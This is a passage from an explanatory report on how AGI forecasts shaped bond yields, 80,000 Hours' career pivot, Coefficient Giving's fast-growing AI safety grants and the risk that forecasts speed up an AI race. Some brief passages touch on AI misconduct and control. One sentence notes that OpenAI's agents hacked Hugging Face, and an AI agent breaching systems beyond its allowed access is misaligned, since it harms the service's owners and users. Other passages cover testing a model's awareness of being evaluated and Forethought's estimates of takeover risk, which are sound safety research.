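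Björkegren found that yields changed by about the same amount after a model release whether the Metaculus date then moved earlier or later. This seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's result, possibly because Björkegren combined open and closed models, whose effects could cancel out. Among closed models alone, yields appeared to fall more when the forecast moved earlier, although the estimate was very imprecise. In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek and still found that yields fell when forecasts moved earlier, but the statistical support was weaker.

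Forecasts of AGI moved in much the same way around open and closed model releases, so changed timelines can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who profits. A closed model concentrates the gains in one developer, while an open one lets many companies build their own systems, possibly with borrowed money. More borrowing would push interest rates up regardless of how far away AGI was.

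## 2025: career decisions made on short forecasts

Someone who leaves a degree or changes fields because they expect AGI soon may need years to undo that decision, whereas an investor who stops believing in AGI can sell the same day. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has explained in unusual detail how AGI forecasts changed its work. Many of the people it advises face similar choices about their own careers.

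### What 80,000 Hours stopped doing

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it also covered subjects such as global health, factory farming and nuclear war. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It thought AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago". It also wanted people to act while they could still influence the laws and norms around AI.

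For the foreseeable future, 80,000 Hours would probably publish no new articles unrelated to AGI, though its old ones stayed online. It would do little or no research on careers in other fields, and less to build up effective altruism, the movement it belongs to, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Only 12 of its 38 main podcast episodes in 2024 were about AI, and it planned to raise that share to about 80 percent over two years. Its job board would still list other jobs but set a higher bar for them, mainly in global health, animal welfare and climate. Adding a listing takes much less time away from AI work than writing an article on another subject.

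The decision by 80,000 Hours to specialize in AI is a clearer case of acting on a forecast than the building of data centers, because rising AI revenue gave the organization no direct reason to change. But its advisers had already been giving priority to people interested in AI, and one forum commenter thought the announcement only made official what had long been true. Shorter timelines therefore explain the extent of the specialization better than the choice of AI.

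### Objections and a changed forecast

Several critics agreed that AI was a top priority. One wanted a separate organization for AGI careers, so that 80,000 Hours could remain a general adviser and keep the reputation it had built over 13 years. Staff replied that they might still create a second website, but that building a new audience would take time and the matter was urgent. The same critic argued that if transformative AI is five years away, specialists in nuclear war and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecast. Staff largely agreed, and counted such work as part of the new strategy where it would help the transition to transformative AI go well.

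A student organizer at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a newcomer to the movement complained that other advisers had received no notice and worried that young people would feel pressured to work on AI. Someone replied that young people could make better decisions if 80,000 Hours was blunt about its views.

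Another commenter objected to using Metaculus's general AI question, which has fairly easy criteria, as evidence for AGI by 2030. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that it was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved.

One forum user asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement contained no such commitment. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, but set a fairly high bar for changing it. One employee said slow AI progress would be "better for the world", even if it damaged the organization's reputation.

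80,000 Hours later pushed back its forecast but kept its strategy. Until January 2026, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to "AGI by 2030". The organization then changed this to "AGI within the next decade" and explained in a footnote that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, with neither period getting more than half of the probability. In a May 2026 account of the strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work would probably exist by 2040 and perhaps much sooner. It chose 2040 as a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated.

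A somewhat later forecast was not necessarily a reason to reverse course. AGI in 2035 would still arrive early in the career of a reader who was 25 in 2025. But the later date weakened the argument that there was no time to build a second organization. Because 80,000 Hours had not published a threshold for reversing the change, outsiders can't tell whether it judged the new dates close enough or found the change too hard to undo. Forecasts soon moved earlier again, and by July Wiblin thought fully automated AI research was plausible in 2028.

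### A doctorate or a job now

People who want to do AI safety research often have to choose between a doctorate and starting work. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues against a doctorate because it takes three to seven years and because employers in machine learning care more about good work than about degrees. *Policy career planning* says a six-year doctorate "seems insane" for someone who thinks the next one to four years are critical.

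*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a doctorate teaches people to develop and judge research ideas, which they need to do to lead research, and that the field is short of research leaders. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that students can leave early if something better comes up. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* advises people to think more about personal fit than about median forecasts, but to check first whether the job requires a doctorate.

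A worked example shows how much the timeline matters. It compares starting now with a five-year doctorate, under these assumptions:

- Someone who starts now does 1 unit of useful work a year for up to 30 years.
- A doctoral student does 0.3 units a year for five years, then 1.5 units a year for up to 25 years.
- A year's work counts only if AGI has not arrived by the end of that year.
- The yearly chance of AGI stays constant at either 15 or 5 percent.
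- A unit of work does the same amount of good in any year, and both paths are open to the person and equally enjoyable.

Multiplying each year's work by the chance that it counts and adding up the 30 years gives the expected total.

| | 15% yearly chance of AGI | 5% yearly chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 5.6 units | 14.9 units |
| Doctorate first | 4.7 units | 17.2 units |
| Yearly output after the doctorate needed to break even | 1.9 units | 1.3 units |

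The better choice depends on the timeline. For someone who thinks the two timelines are equally likely, the doctorate is better, averaging 10.9 units compared with 10.3 for the other choice. The slower timeline affects that average more because it contains more working years. The two choices would be equal if a year's work did about 2.4 times as much good on the faster timeline, but Forethought doubts that work clearly does more good per year when AGI comes soon.

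The growth of the AI safety field can matter as much as the arrival of AGI in deciding when to start work. A commenter on *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* thought a researcher seemed more useful in a field of 300 than in one of 1,500. If each person's work loses 10 percent of its value every year as others join, starting now is better on both timelines.

The freedom to leave a doctorate helps most at the beginning. If a student learns after one year that the 15 percent figure is right, and the year has not made them more productive, leaving is better than finishing. After two years, finishing is slightly better, because the higher output is only three years away.

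### Building skills or using them

The post on AGI timelines describes newcomers who adopt short timelines and immediately drop everything for projects that might produce results quickly, although many lack the skills to contribute much. In its exercise, they write down their probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make a plan for each date, and estimate how much good each plan would do. They then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. A student who could do almost nothing useful by 2027 may be right to plan for 2032 even if 2027 is more likely.

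Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said in an interview that how people should respond to short forecasts depends on their experience, because a senior official can use existing influence at once while a new graduate has little to use (Qureshi 2026, *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*). Todd also thinks many people can move into AI risk work within months. He suggests reading the main texts, taking a short course, asking potential employers what they need, and producing a piece of work to show them. Some applicants can use skills they already have, since many organizations told 80,000 Hours that they were short of operations staff, such as managers and accountants.

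### Companies, government and savings

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to take a job at an AI company, because an existing company would probably build the first AGI and university researchers find it harder to work on the most advanced models. Geoffrey Miller, a commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement, argued that the organization had done a lot of harm by encouraging people to take such jobs. He said companies hired people worried about AI risk, gained a reputation for caution, and kept racing toward AGI. 80,000 Hours staff replied that they were less pessimistic about AGI than he was and doubted that the world would stop developing it. Their announcement had listed work at AI companies among the roles where people can do a lot of accidental harm.

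What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team supports Miller's view, since the company never gave the team the computing power it had promised. But before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its researchers could test the model's awareness of being evaluated only because they worked there. Someone choosing a job therefore needs to know what the team can do, and whether managers would act on a result if doing so delayed a product.

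Opportunities to change government policy may last only months, so *Policy career planning* recommends being ready to drop a plan that suited earlier conditions. Another forum contributor advised against relying too much on national policy in plans that must work before 2030. The EU's slow start on enforcing its rules for AI models supports that caution. People entering government now may have more influence on how officials apply existing laws than on new ones.

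Someone who expects AGI within ten years may also see little point in saving for retirement, because they expect to be rich or dead before they need the money. If they are wrong, a 30-year-old who skips $5,000 of saving a year for ten years will have about $213,000 less at 65, assuming a return of 5 percent a year after inflation. AGI could also make savings more important. Todd cites an Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold after AGI and crash some years later, when many people would have to live on what they owned.

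### Counts and anecdotes

Competition for places in AI safety is strong. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7 percent, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. Applicants could choose more than one track, and more than three-quarters chose experimental research, while a fifth chose policy and strategy. Figures for one cohort can't show whether applications rose as forecasts moved earlier.

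MATS also reports that 80 percent of the fellows who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. That is good evidence that people stay in the field, but they had already beaten strong competition to enter it.

80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organizations for its *Half-year update* and learned of about 181 new placements made through its job board. Not all were in AI safety, because the board also covers other fields. 80,000 Hours also received more weak candidates than in 2024, perhaps because more people wanted the jobs or because AI had made applications easier to write. It estimates that only a few thousand people work on making advanced AI go well.

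None of these counts shows why people applied. Some applicants may expect AGI by 2030, while others may want interesting work in a growing industry. MATS could separate these motives by asking applicants when they expect AGI and what they would do if it were 20 years away.

Evidence about students who left university because of AGI is mostly anecdotal. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore quotes a former MIT student who had been "concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Other students were leaving to join AI startups, but they may have wanted money or experience and had no fear of AGI. In an opinion piece, Hooper calls leaving university to prepare for disaster a luxury, since it takes family support or good connections, and most students need a degree to find work.

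### When the forecast is wrong

Radiology shows the risk of acting on predictions too early. For years people expected AI to replace radiologists because it was good at recognizing images. Todd says employment in the field has instead grown and American radiologists earn about $500,000 a year, partly because they spend only about a third of their time analyzing images. A medical student who avoided the field because of those predictions gave up a well-paid career.

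Leaving university has a similar risk. In *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI*, one contributor strongly discouraged leaving for almost anyone without an excellent alternative. The contributor suspected that degrees might become more valuable as AI made it harder for employers to tell applicants apart with work tests. Someone who leaves to enter AI safety may also not get in, because there is competition for places.

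The work can also be stressful for people who take the danger seriously. One commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement thought they might be a decent AI safety researcher but had decided against becoming one, partly because it would "totally fry my nerves". Staff replied that they had no official guidance on this, but it was one reason they did not recommend AI work to everyone.

Todd considers three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. Someone who learns to manage people, write clearly or judge research can use those skills in all three. This plan may do less good than a successful bet on one date, but the person still has a career if AGI doesn't arrive then.

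One forum commenter argued for acting as if timelines are short, because people can return to slower plans if AGI takes longer than expected but can't switch to faster ones once it has arrived. This works best when the first step is easy to reverse. A student who takes a year's leave to try safety research can return to the degree, but one who gives up their place may not get it back.

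## 2024 to 2026: safety funders spend faster

Many organizations that hire AI safety researchers rely on grants, so a newcomer's chance of a job depends partly on how quickly donors spend. The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

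These are commitments, and many cover several years, so actual spending rises more slowly. For example, Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. Totals also depend on what people count. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts Coefficient's 2025 total at more than $400 million, probably because it includes more kinds of AI work. In 2017, all donors together gave around $9 million to AI safety.

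### How grantmaking changed

In spring 2026 Coefficient's staff looked for ways to decide faster. They shortened investigations and dropped steps that caused delay, especially for proposals that were clearly good enough to fund. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

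Grants also became larger. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks came in 2026. Its staff encourage strong grantees to ask for more, including money for computing power and for salaries that can attract top researchers. The staff also look for founders for organizations they think should exist, and in September opened a call for them, *Project Tailwind*.

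The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026. Pirate Wires (2026) put it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution's researchers want to use AI to speed up alignment theory and rigorous experiments. They think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but they also say AI models have only now become good enough to make progress on theory, so short timelines are not the only reason for starting in 2026.

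Coefficient Giving's clearest response to short timelines is a team that Claire Zabel started in 2025. The team finds and launches projects that would be especially useful if transformative AI arrives soon, according to Coefficient's staff profile *Claire Zabel*. Coefficient's other AI teams divide their work by subject and hedge across different dates. Some of its staff therefore plan specifically for early arrival, instead of everyone planning for the median date.

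### Two reasons for the hurry

The head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives shorter AGI timelines, including their own, as one reason for the urgency. Their own timelines shortened because of developments that had already happened: better models, AI agents that write code, fast revenue growth at AI companies and daily use of AI. The grantmaking head also thinks most of the grants would be worth making even if AGI were a long way off.

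Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors, mostly people who became rich from AI. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient wants them to be big enough to use the new money well when it comes.

Coefficient's giving to global health suggests how much the second reason could explain on its own. Coefficient initially allocated $175 million for 2026 to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to save lives in poor countries. It raised that to $1 billion in July, and in November it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) cites the expected donors, the time charities need to grow, and a long-standing wish to spend faster on the part of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures supplies the money. Coefficient therefore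 increased its 2026 allocation nearly sixfold without citing AGI timelines, and its AI safety grants might also have grown a great deal if timelines had not been a reason.

The growth in 2025 also fits poorly with the forecasts. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its AI safety commitments that year, while the Metaculus median for general AI shifted to a date more than two years later. Coefficient said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI was making technical safety research more productive, and was now catching up. Shorter timelines better explain the further increase in 2026, when forecasts moved earlier again.

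### Government and company money

Governments and AI companies give much less to outside safety researchers. The British institute started a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million (AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025)). Companies, philanthropists and the Canadian institute also support it. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Resolution alone received more than four times as much as all of those projects combined.

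| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in its first round | Outside alignment research |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million | Contribution to the Alignment Project |
| British government, October 2026 | £120 million and £100 million | The AI Security Institute, and a laboratory for AI and biological threats |
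| Anthropic | 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the offer price | A public benefit fund for many causes |

OpenAI announced its contribution in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Coefficient committed more than that amount on an average day in August. This comparison leaves out safety research inside AI companies, which OpenAI says it funds heavily.

The largest potential sums would come from company shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that Anthropic also matched some early employees' donations at three to one, and that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of the company. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, but it would be worth about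 $220 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation.

Perhaps little of this money will reach AI safety. Anthropic expects much of its safety research to stay inside the company, and suggests the new fund could be used partly to address AI's effects on jobs. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026.

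### Spending now or later

A foundation that waits can invest its money and learn more, but AGI may arrive first. Suppose it can either spend a dollar on safety today or invest it for two years, and the money is useless if AGI comes before then. The last column shows the expected good from the saved dollar, counting a dollar spent today as 1.

| Yearly return | Yearly chance of AGI | Total safety funding in two years | Value of waiting |
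|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | Unchanged | 1.10 |
| 7% | 15% | Unchanged | 0.83 |
| 50% | 15% | Unchanged | 1.63 |
| 50% | 15% | Four times as large | 0.81 |

With an ordinary return of 7 percent, the foundation should spend now if it puts the yearly chance of AGI above about 6.5 percent. A donor who holds shares in a fast-growing AI company might do better to wait even if the chance is 15 percent. But many new donors are expected, which makes it better for that donor to spend before they arrive. If results grow with the square root of total funding, an extra dollar achieves half as much once funding quadruples.

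Money might still be useful after AI has automated most research, because donors could pay for AI labor. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss this use of money in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). A donor who finds that plausible has a reason to save some money, provided money still has value then and AI companies will sell the labor.

### Forethought's estimate of leverage

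In a January 2026 research note from Forethought, Taylor and MacAskill ask whether people should concentrate on early or late AGI. They consider full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and set aside how likely each date is. For work to prevent an AI takeover, they multiply how much the work lowers the chance of a takeover by how good the future would be without one.

They think experienced researchers and policy specialists can probably lower the chance of a takeover most if AI research is automated by 2027. The danger is greater in that case because AI would improve faster and institutions would have less time to react. Fewer people would be working to prevent a takeover. People already in the field also know staff at today's leading companies, but by 2035 other companies, a government project or Chinese developers may be ahead.

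The same shortage of time makes it harder for donors to spend well. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because organizations would first have to find and train people. With eight more years, the field could grow. Effective altruism has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. Progress after automation would probably also be slower, so donors might have longer to pay for AI workers that are about as capable as people and still under human control. But governments and other donors would also have more time to notice the problem, which would leave less for any one donor to do.

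Each of them estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by giving probabilities for four things that have to go right. Each probability assumes that the things listed above it have gone right.

| Condition | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
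| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| They don't lock in mistakes or fail to cooperate | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The future is worth 29 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by Taylor's numbers and 54 percent more by MacAskill's, a range they round to 30 to 50 percent. Someone who could lower the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that people who can start work immediately could have that much more effect in the 2027 case. They are less convinced that donors could, and advise donors to focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

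The inputs are extremely speculative. Nearly all the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two conditions, and Taylor and MacAskill describe figures for both as "illegible guesses". They disagree by more than a factor of three about how likely it is that people with good enough values would have power. They also write that the 2027 case could easily have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day.

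The low score for 2045 depends heavily on a political judgment. Taylor thinks China is more likely to lead in AI by then, and puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 percent if China dominates, compared with roughly 7 to 22 percent if the United States does. The note also contains an arithmetic error: Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. With the correct product, the 2035 case is about 75 percent better than the 2045 case, not 93 percent.

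A donor who thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 needs to reduce risk by only about 0.65 to 0.77 points in the 2027 case to match a 1-point reduction in the 2035 case. Forecasts have moved earlier since January, which weakens the note's advice to donors but doesn't change its analysis of leverage.

### Too few people to assess grants

AI safety funding has grown faster than the number of people who can decide how to spend it. By a rough estimate, 30 to 60 people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants in March 2026. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient quoted by 80,000 Hours, expects a new grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He says that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually sits in an account for another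 year.

Grantmaking is hard to speed up because grantmakers rarely have a formula for judging AI safety proposals. They need to know whether similar projects have failed, whether the applicants can carry out the plan, and what the applicants' former colleagues think of them. When no good proposal exists, grantmakers may have to think of a project and persuade someone to leave a job to run it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Few programs train people to do this, and funders are reluctant to trust someone inexperienced with millions of dollars.

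Safety funders have money waiting to be spent, even though well-known safety groups could probably use another $10 million each. Some of these groups don't want to depend further on Coefficient, and others have just received a large grant. Some could use more money well, but not as well as the best alternatives. Funders also need time to assess new plans, even from groups they know.

Most of the evidence for the shortage of grantmakers comes from people who are trying to hire them. 80,000 Hours discloses in its article that Coefficient is also its main funder and that the article's author used to work at Coefficient. Still, Coefficient has a good reason not to exaggerate the shortage, since it is admitting that it can't spend its own money fast enough.

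### Haste and waste

Faster decisions will produce more bad grants. Suppose careful investigation allows 100 grants a year, of which 80 succeed, and quicker investigation allows 150, of which 105 succeed. If a failed grant only wastes money, and money is plentiful, the quicker method is better by 25 successes. If each failure does as much harm as a success does good, the two methods are equally good, each with a net benefit of 60 successes.

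Some failed grants cause harm. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted paying for advocacy that provoked a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. But slow decisions can also do harm. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient described two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. She thought they would probably not have started their organization if Coefficient had taken longer.

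Large grants can also move researchers between organizations without adding many to the field. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at the British AI Security Institute, and Resolution announced at its launch that others from the institute's alignment team were joining. They may do better work with more money and computing power, but the government lost experienced staff just as it was expanding the institute. Coefficient Giving says it still rejects many good proposals and doesn't think every organization should grow. Making $52 million of Resolution's grant conditional gives the funder some protection if the plan goes badly.

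### One donor and one industry

Coefficient Giving provided well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024, so its mistakes and preferences affect the whole field. Its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, has stopped supporting some subjects, and some conservative policy groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Coefficient has responded by looking for other donors. In October 2025 it said it could usually find grants for them to fund that were two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones Good Ventures would make. Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

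Some groups have diversified their funding. FAR.AI's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as Coefficient (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Resolution is starting with Coefficient as its only funder and hopes to raise money elsewhere once it has results.

New donors would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures but more dependent on AI companies' share prices. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Stan argues that this kind of independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies being investigated. A donor whose wealth is largely in AI shares could lose money if a grantee's findings delayed a product. Policy groups can't rely on Anthropic's fund, because the company has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political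 giving.

Share prices could also collapse. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few people familiar with the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One guessed that the chance was above 10 percent. Such a fall would cut Anthropic's fund from $75 billion to $15 billion, and Chen suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI. Another person replied that safety funding might matter much less after a crash, presumably because AGI would then be further away. That is somewhat reassuring for donors, but less so for a group like Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity and would still have to pay its staff.

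## Whether short forecasts speed up AI development

Most officials, researchers and donors who hurried because they expected AGI soon wanted to be ready for it. But the same expectation may also make AGI arrive sooner, if it leads investors to fund more computing power and rivals to race each other. People who publish a short forecast as a warning could then reduce the time left to prepare.

### The proposed loop

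The argument has five steps:

- People come to expect AGI sooner.
- Investors put more money into AI, and companies and governments feel more pressure to beat their rivals.
- Developers buy more computing power and hire more researchers.
- AI improves faster.
- Forecasters notice the improvement and move their dates earlier again.

Two similar loops don't depend on forecasts. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. AI systems that can do AI research also speed up work on their successors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes both. Because of these loops, it is easy to blame forecasts for progress they did not cause.

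### How much time extra money buys

Suppose the training compute of the largest models grows G-fold a year, and that belief in AGI multiplies it by m compared with what developers would otherwise have used. They then reach any given amount of compute sooner by:

years gained = ln(m) / ln(G)

If m is 2 and G is 4, they gain half a year, because compute that quadruples every year doubles every six months. The table shows the gain in months for other values. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured m.

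| Share of compute that exists because people expect AGI | m | Compute doubles yearly | Compute quadruples yearly | Compute quadruples and algorithms become three times as efficient yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 4 | 24 | 12 | 6.7 |

Even if half of all training compute exists only because people expect AGI, the extra compute speeds up development by six months, assuming compute grows fourfold a year. The gain is smaller if algorithms are improving quickly, because extra chips then account for less of the progress. The table leaves out researchers hired with the extra money, who would add to the gain by improving algorithms.

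In Wachter and Wachter's investment model, companies wanted 78 percent more capital when the yearly chance of another jump in AI productivity rose from zero to 50 percent. If training compute also rose by 78 percent, developers would reach a given level of compute about five months sooner, assuming it otherwise grows fourfold a year.

The gain is larger if belief in AGI raises the growth rate of compute and keeps it high. If compute grows fourfold a year instead of threefold, developers have 2.4 times as much after three years, which puts them about nine months ahead. After ten years, they would be more than two and a half years ahead.

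The feedback comes on top of this. Suppose that each year by which people expect AGI sooner brings its actual arrival forward by g years. A technical surprise that brings AGI one year closer leads people to expect it a year sooner, and their response brings it g years closer still. They notice this too and respond again, so the total is:

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

If g is 0.25, the one-year surprise becomes 1.33 years, and if g is 0.5, it becomes two years. If g is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, although in practice developers would run out of chips, power or money.

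By the first formula, at fourfold growth, g reaches 1 only if people quadruple training compute for every year they take off the expected date. If they raise it by 20 percent instead, g is 0.13 and the feedback adds about 15 percent to the original shift. Short forecasts could therefore speed up AI development without causing a runaway.

Faster progress after a forecast is poor evidence that the forecast was right, because a baseless forecast can also speed up progress. Suppose a persuasive but baseless essay makes everyone expect AGI two years sooner, and g is 0.25. The response brings AGI eight months closer. Forecasters see the faster progress and move their dates another eight months earlier, so their forecast is still two years too early.

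### Companies founded out of fear

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, notes in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) that the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all set out to develop AGI. Some of them feared it. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said in a 2011 interview that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, and that AI was his number one risk for the century. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December.

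People clearly started these companies because of their beliefs about AGI, as the companies had no products to sell at first. Those beliefs were not always about timing, since OpenAI's founders said at its launch that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come. It is unclear how much sooner AGI will arrive because of these companies. Google's researchers had already invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and many of OpenAI's staff could have worked at Google instead. OpenAI probably caused chatbots to be widely used sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

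Anthropic's founders worried about this problem. In the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 people and a working chatbot, and some employees wanted to hold it back because they thought a successful release would push other labs to rush out their own. Dario Amodei agreed enough to wait, as Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and labs began racing anyway. Amodei later told *Time* of the decision to wait, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

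The delay held back a product for a few months at most, while Anthropic went on developing its models. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may determine what happens to everyone, which is one reason the 2026 proposals to slow AI development call for joint action. Anthropic may even have sped up development without releasing anything. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that rumors of its chatbot had led OpenAI's managers to hurry ChatGPT out. If so, Anthropic's entry into the field started the race it was trying to avoid. But other companies joined because of ChatGPT's popularity, which they could see without any forecast of AGI.

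### "Situational Awareness" and the Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that superintelligence would give a decisive military and economic advantage and that the free world's survival depended on staying ahead of China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy.

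Aschenbrenner also argued for racing on safety grounds. A country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at the critical moment to work on alignment, and could then negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not start a war to stop the US from winning, and that the US government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in the United States.

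Aschenbrenner's essay reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, but its effect on investment is hard to find. He started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, and Transformer put its size at more than $1.5 billion in 2026. That is about 0.2 percent of what the five largest cloud companies were expected to invest that year. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owners and doesn't directly fund new projects. The cloud companies were already increasing their spending when the essay came out, and Aschenbrenner based his forecast partly on such trends continuing.

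In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman had already made the same comparison in 2017, when he warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

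The recommendation shows that ideas about an AGI race had reached an official body, but the commission can't fund a program itself. OpenAI's Stargate project, announced two months later, was privately funded.

Belief in near-term AGI affected US policy toward China. Some Biden administration officials feared that whichever country built AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer describes this fear as one reason for the October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. Such controls probably slow AI development in China, but they may speed it up in the United States by intensifying competition, so they could either hasten or delay the world's first AGI.

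The Trump administration still described AI development as a race but was divided over whether AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Officials could therefore remove rules and speed up data center construction without believing that AGI was close.

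### What happens in a race

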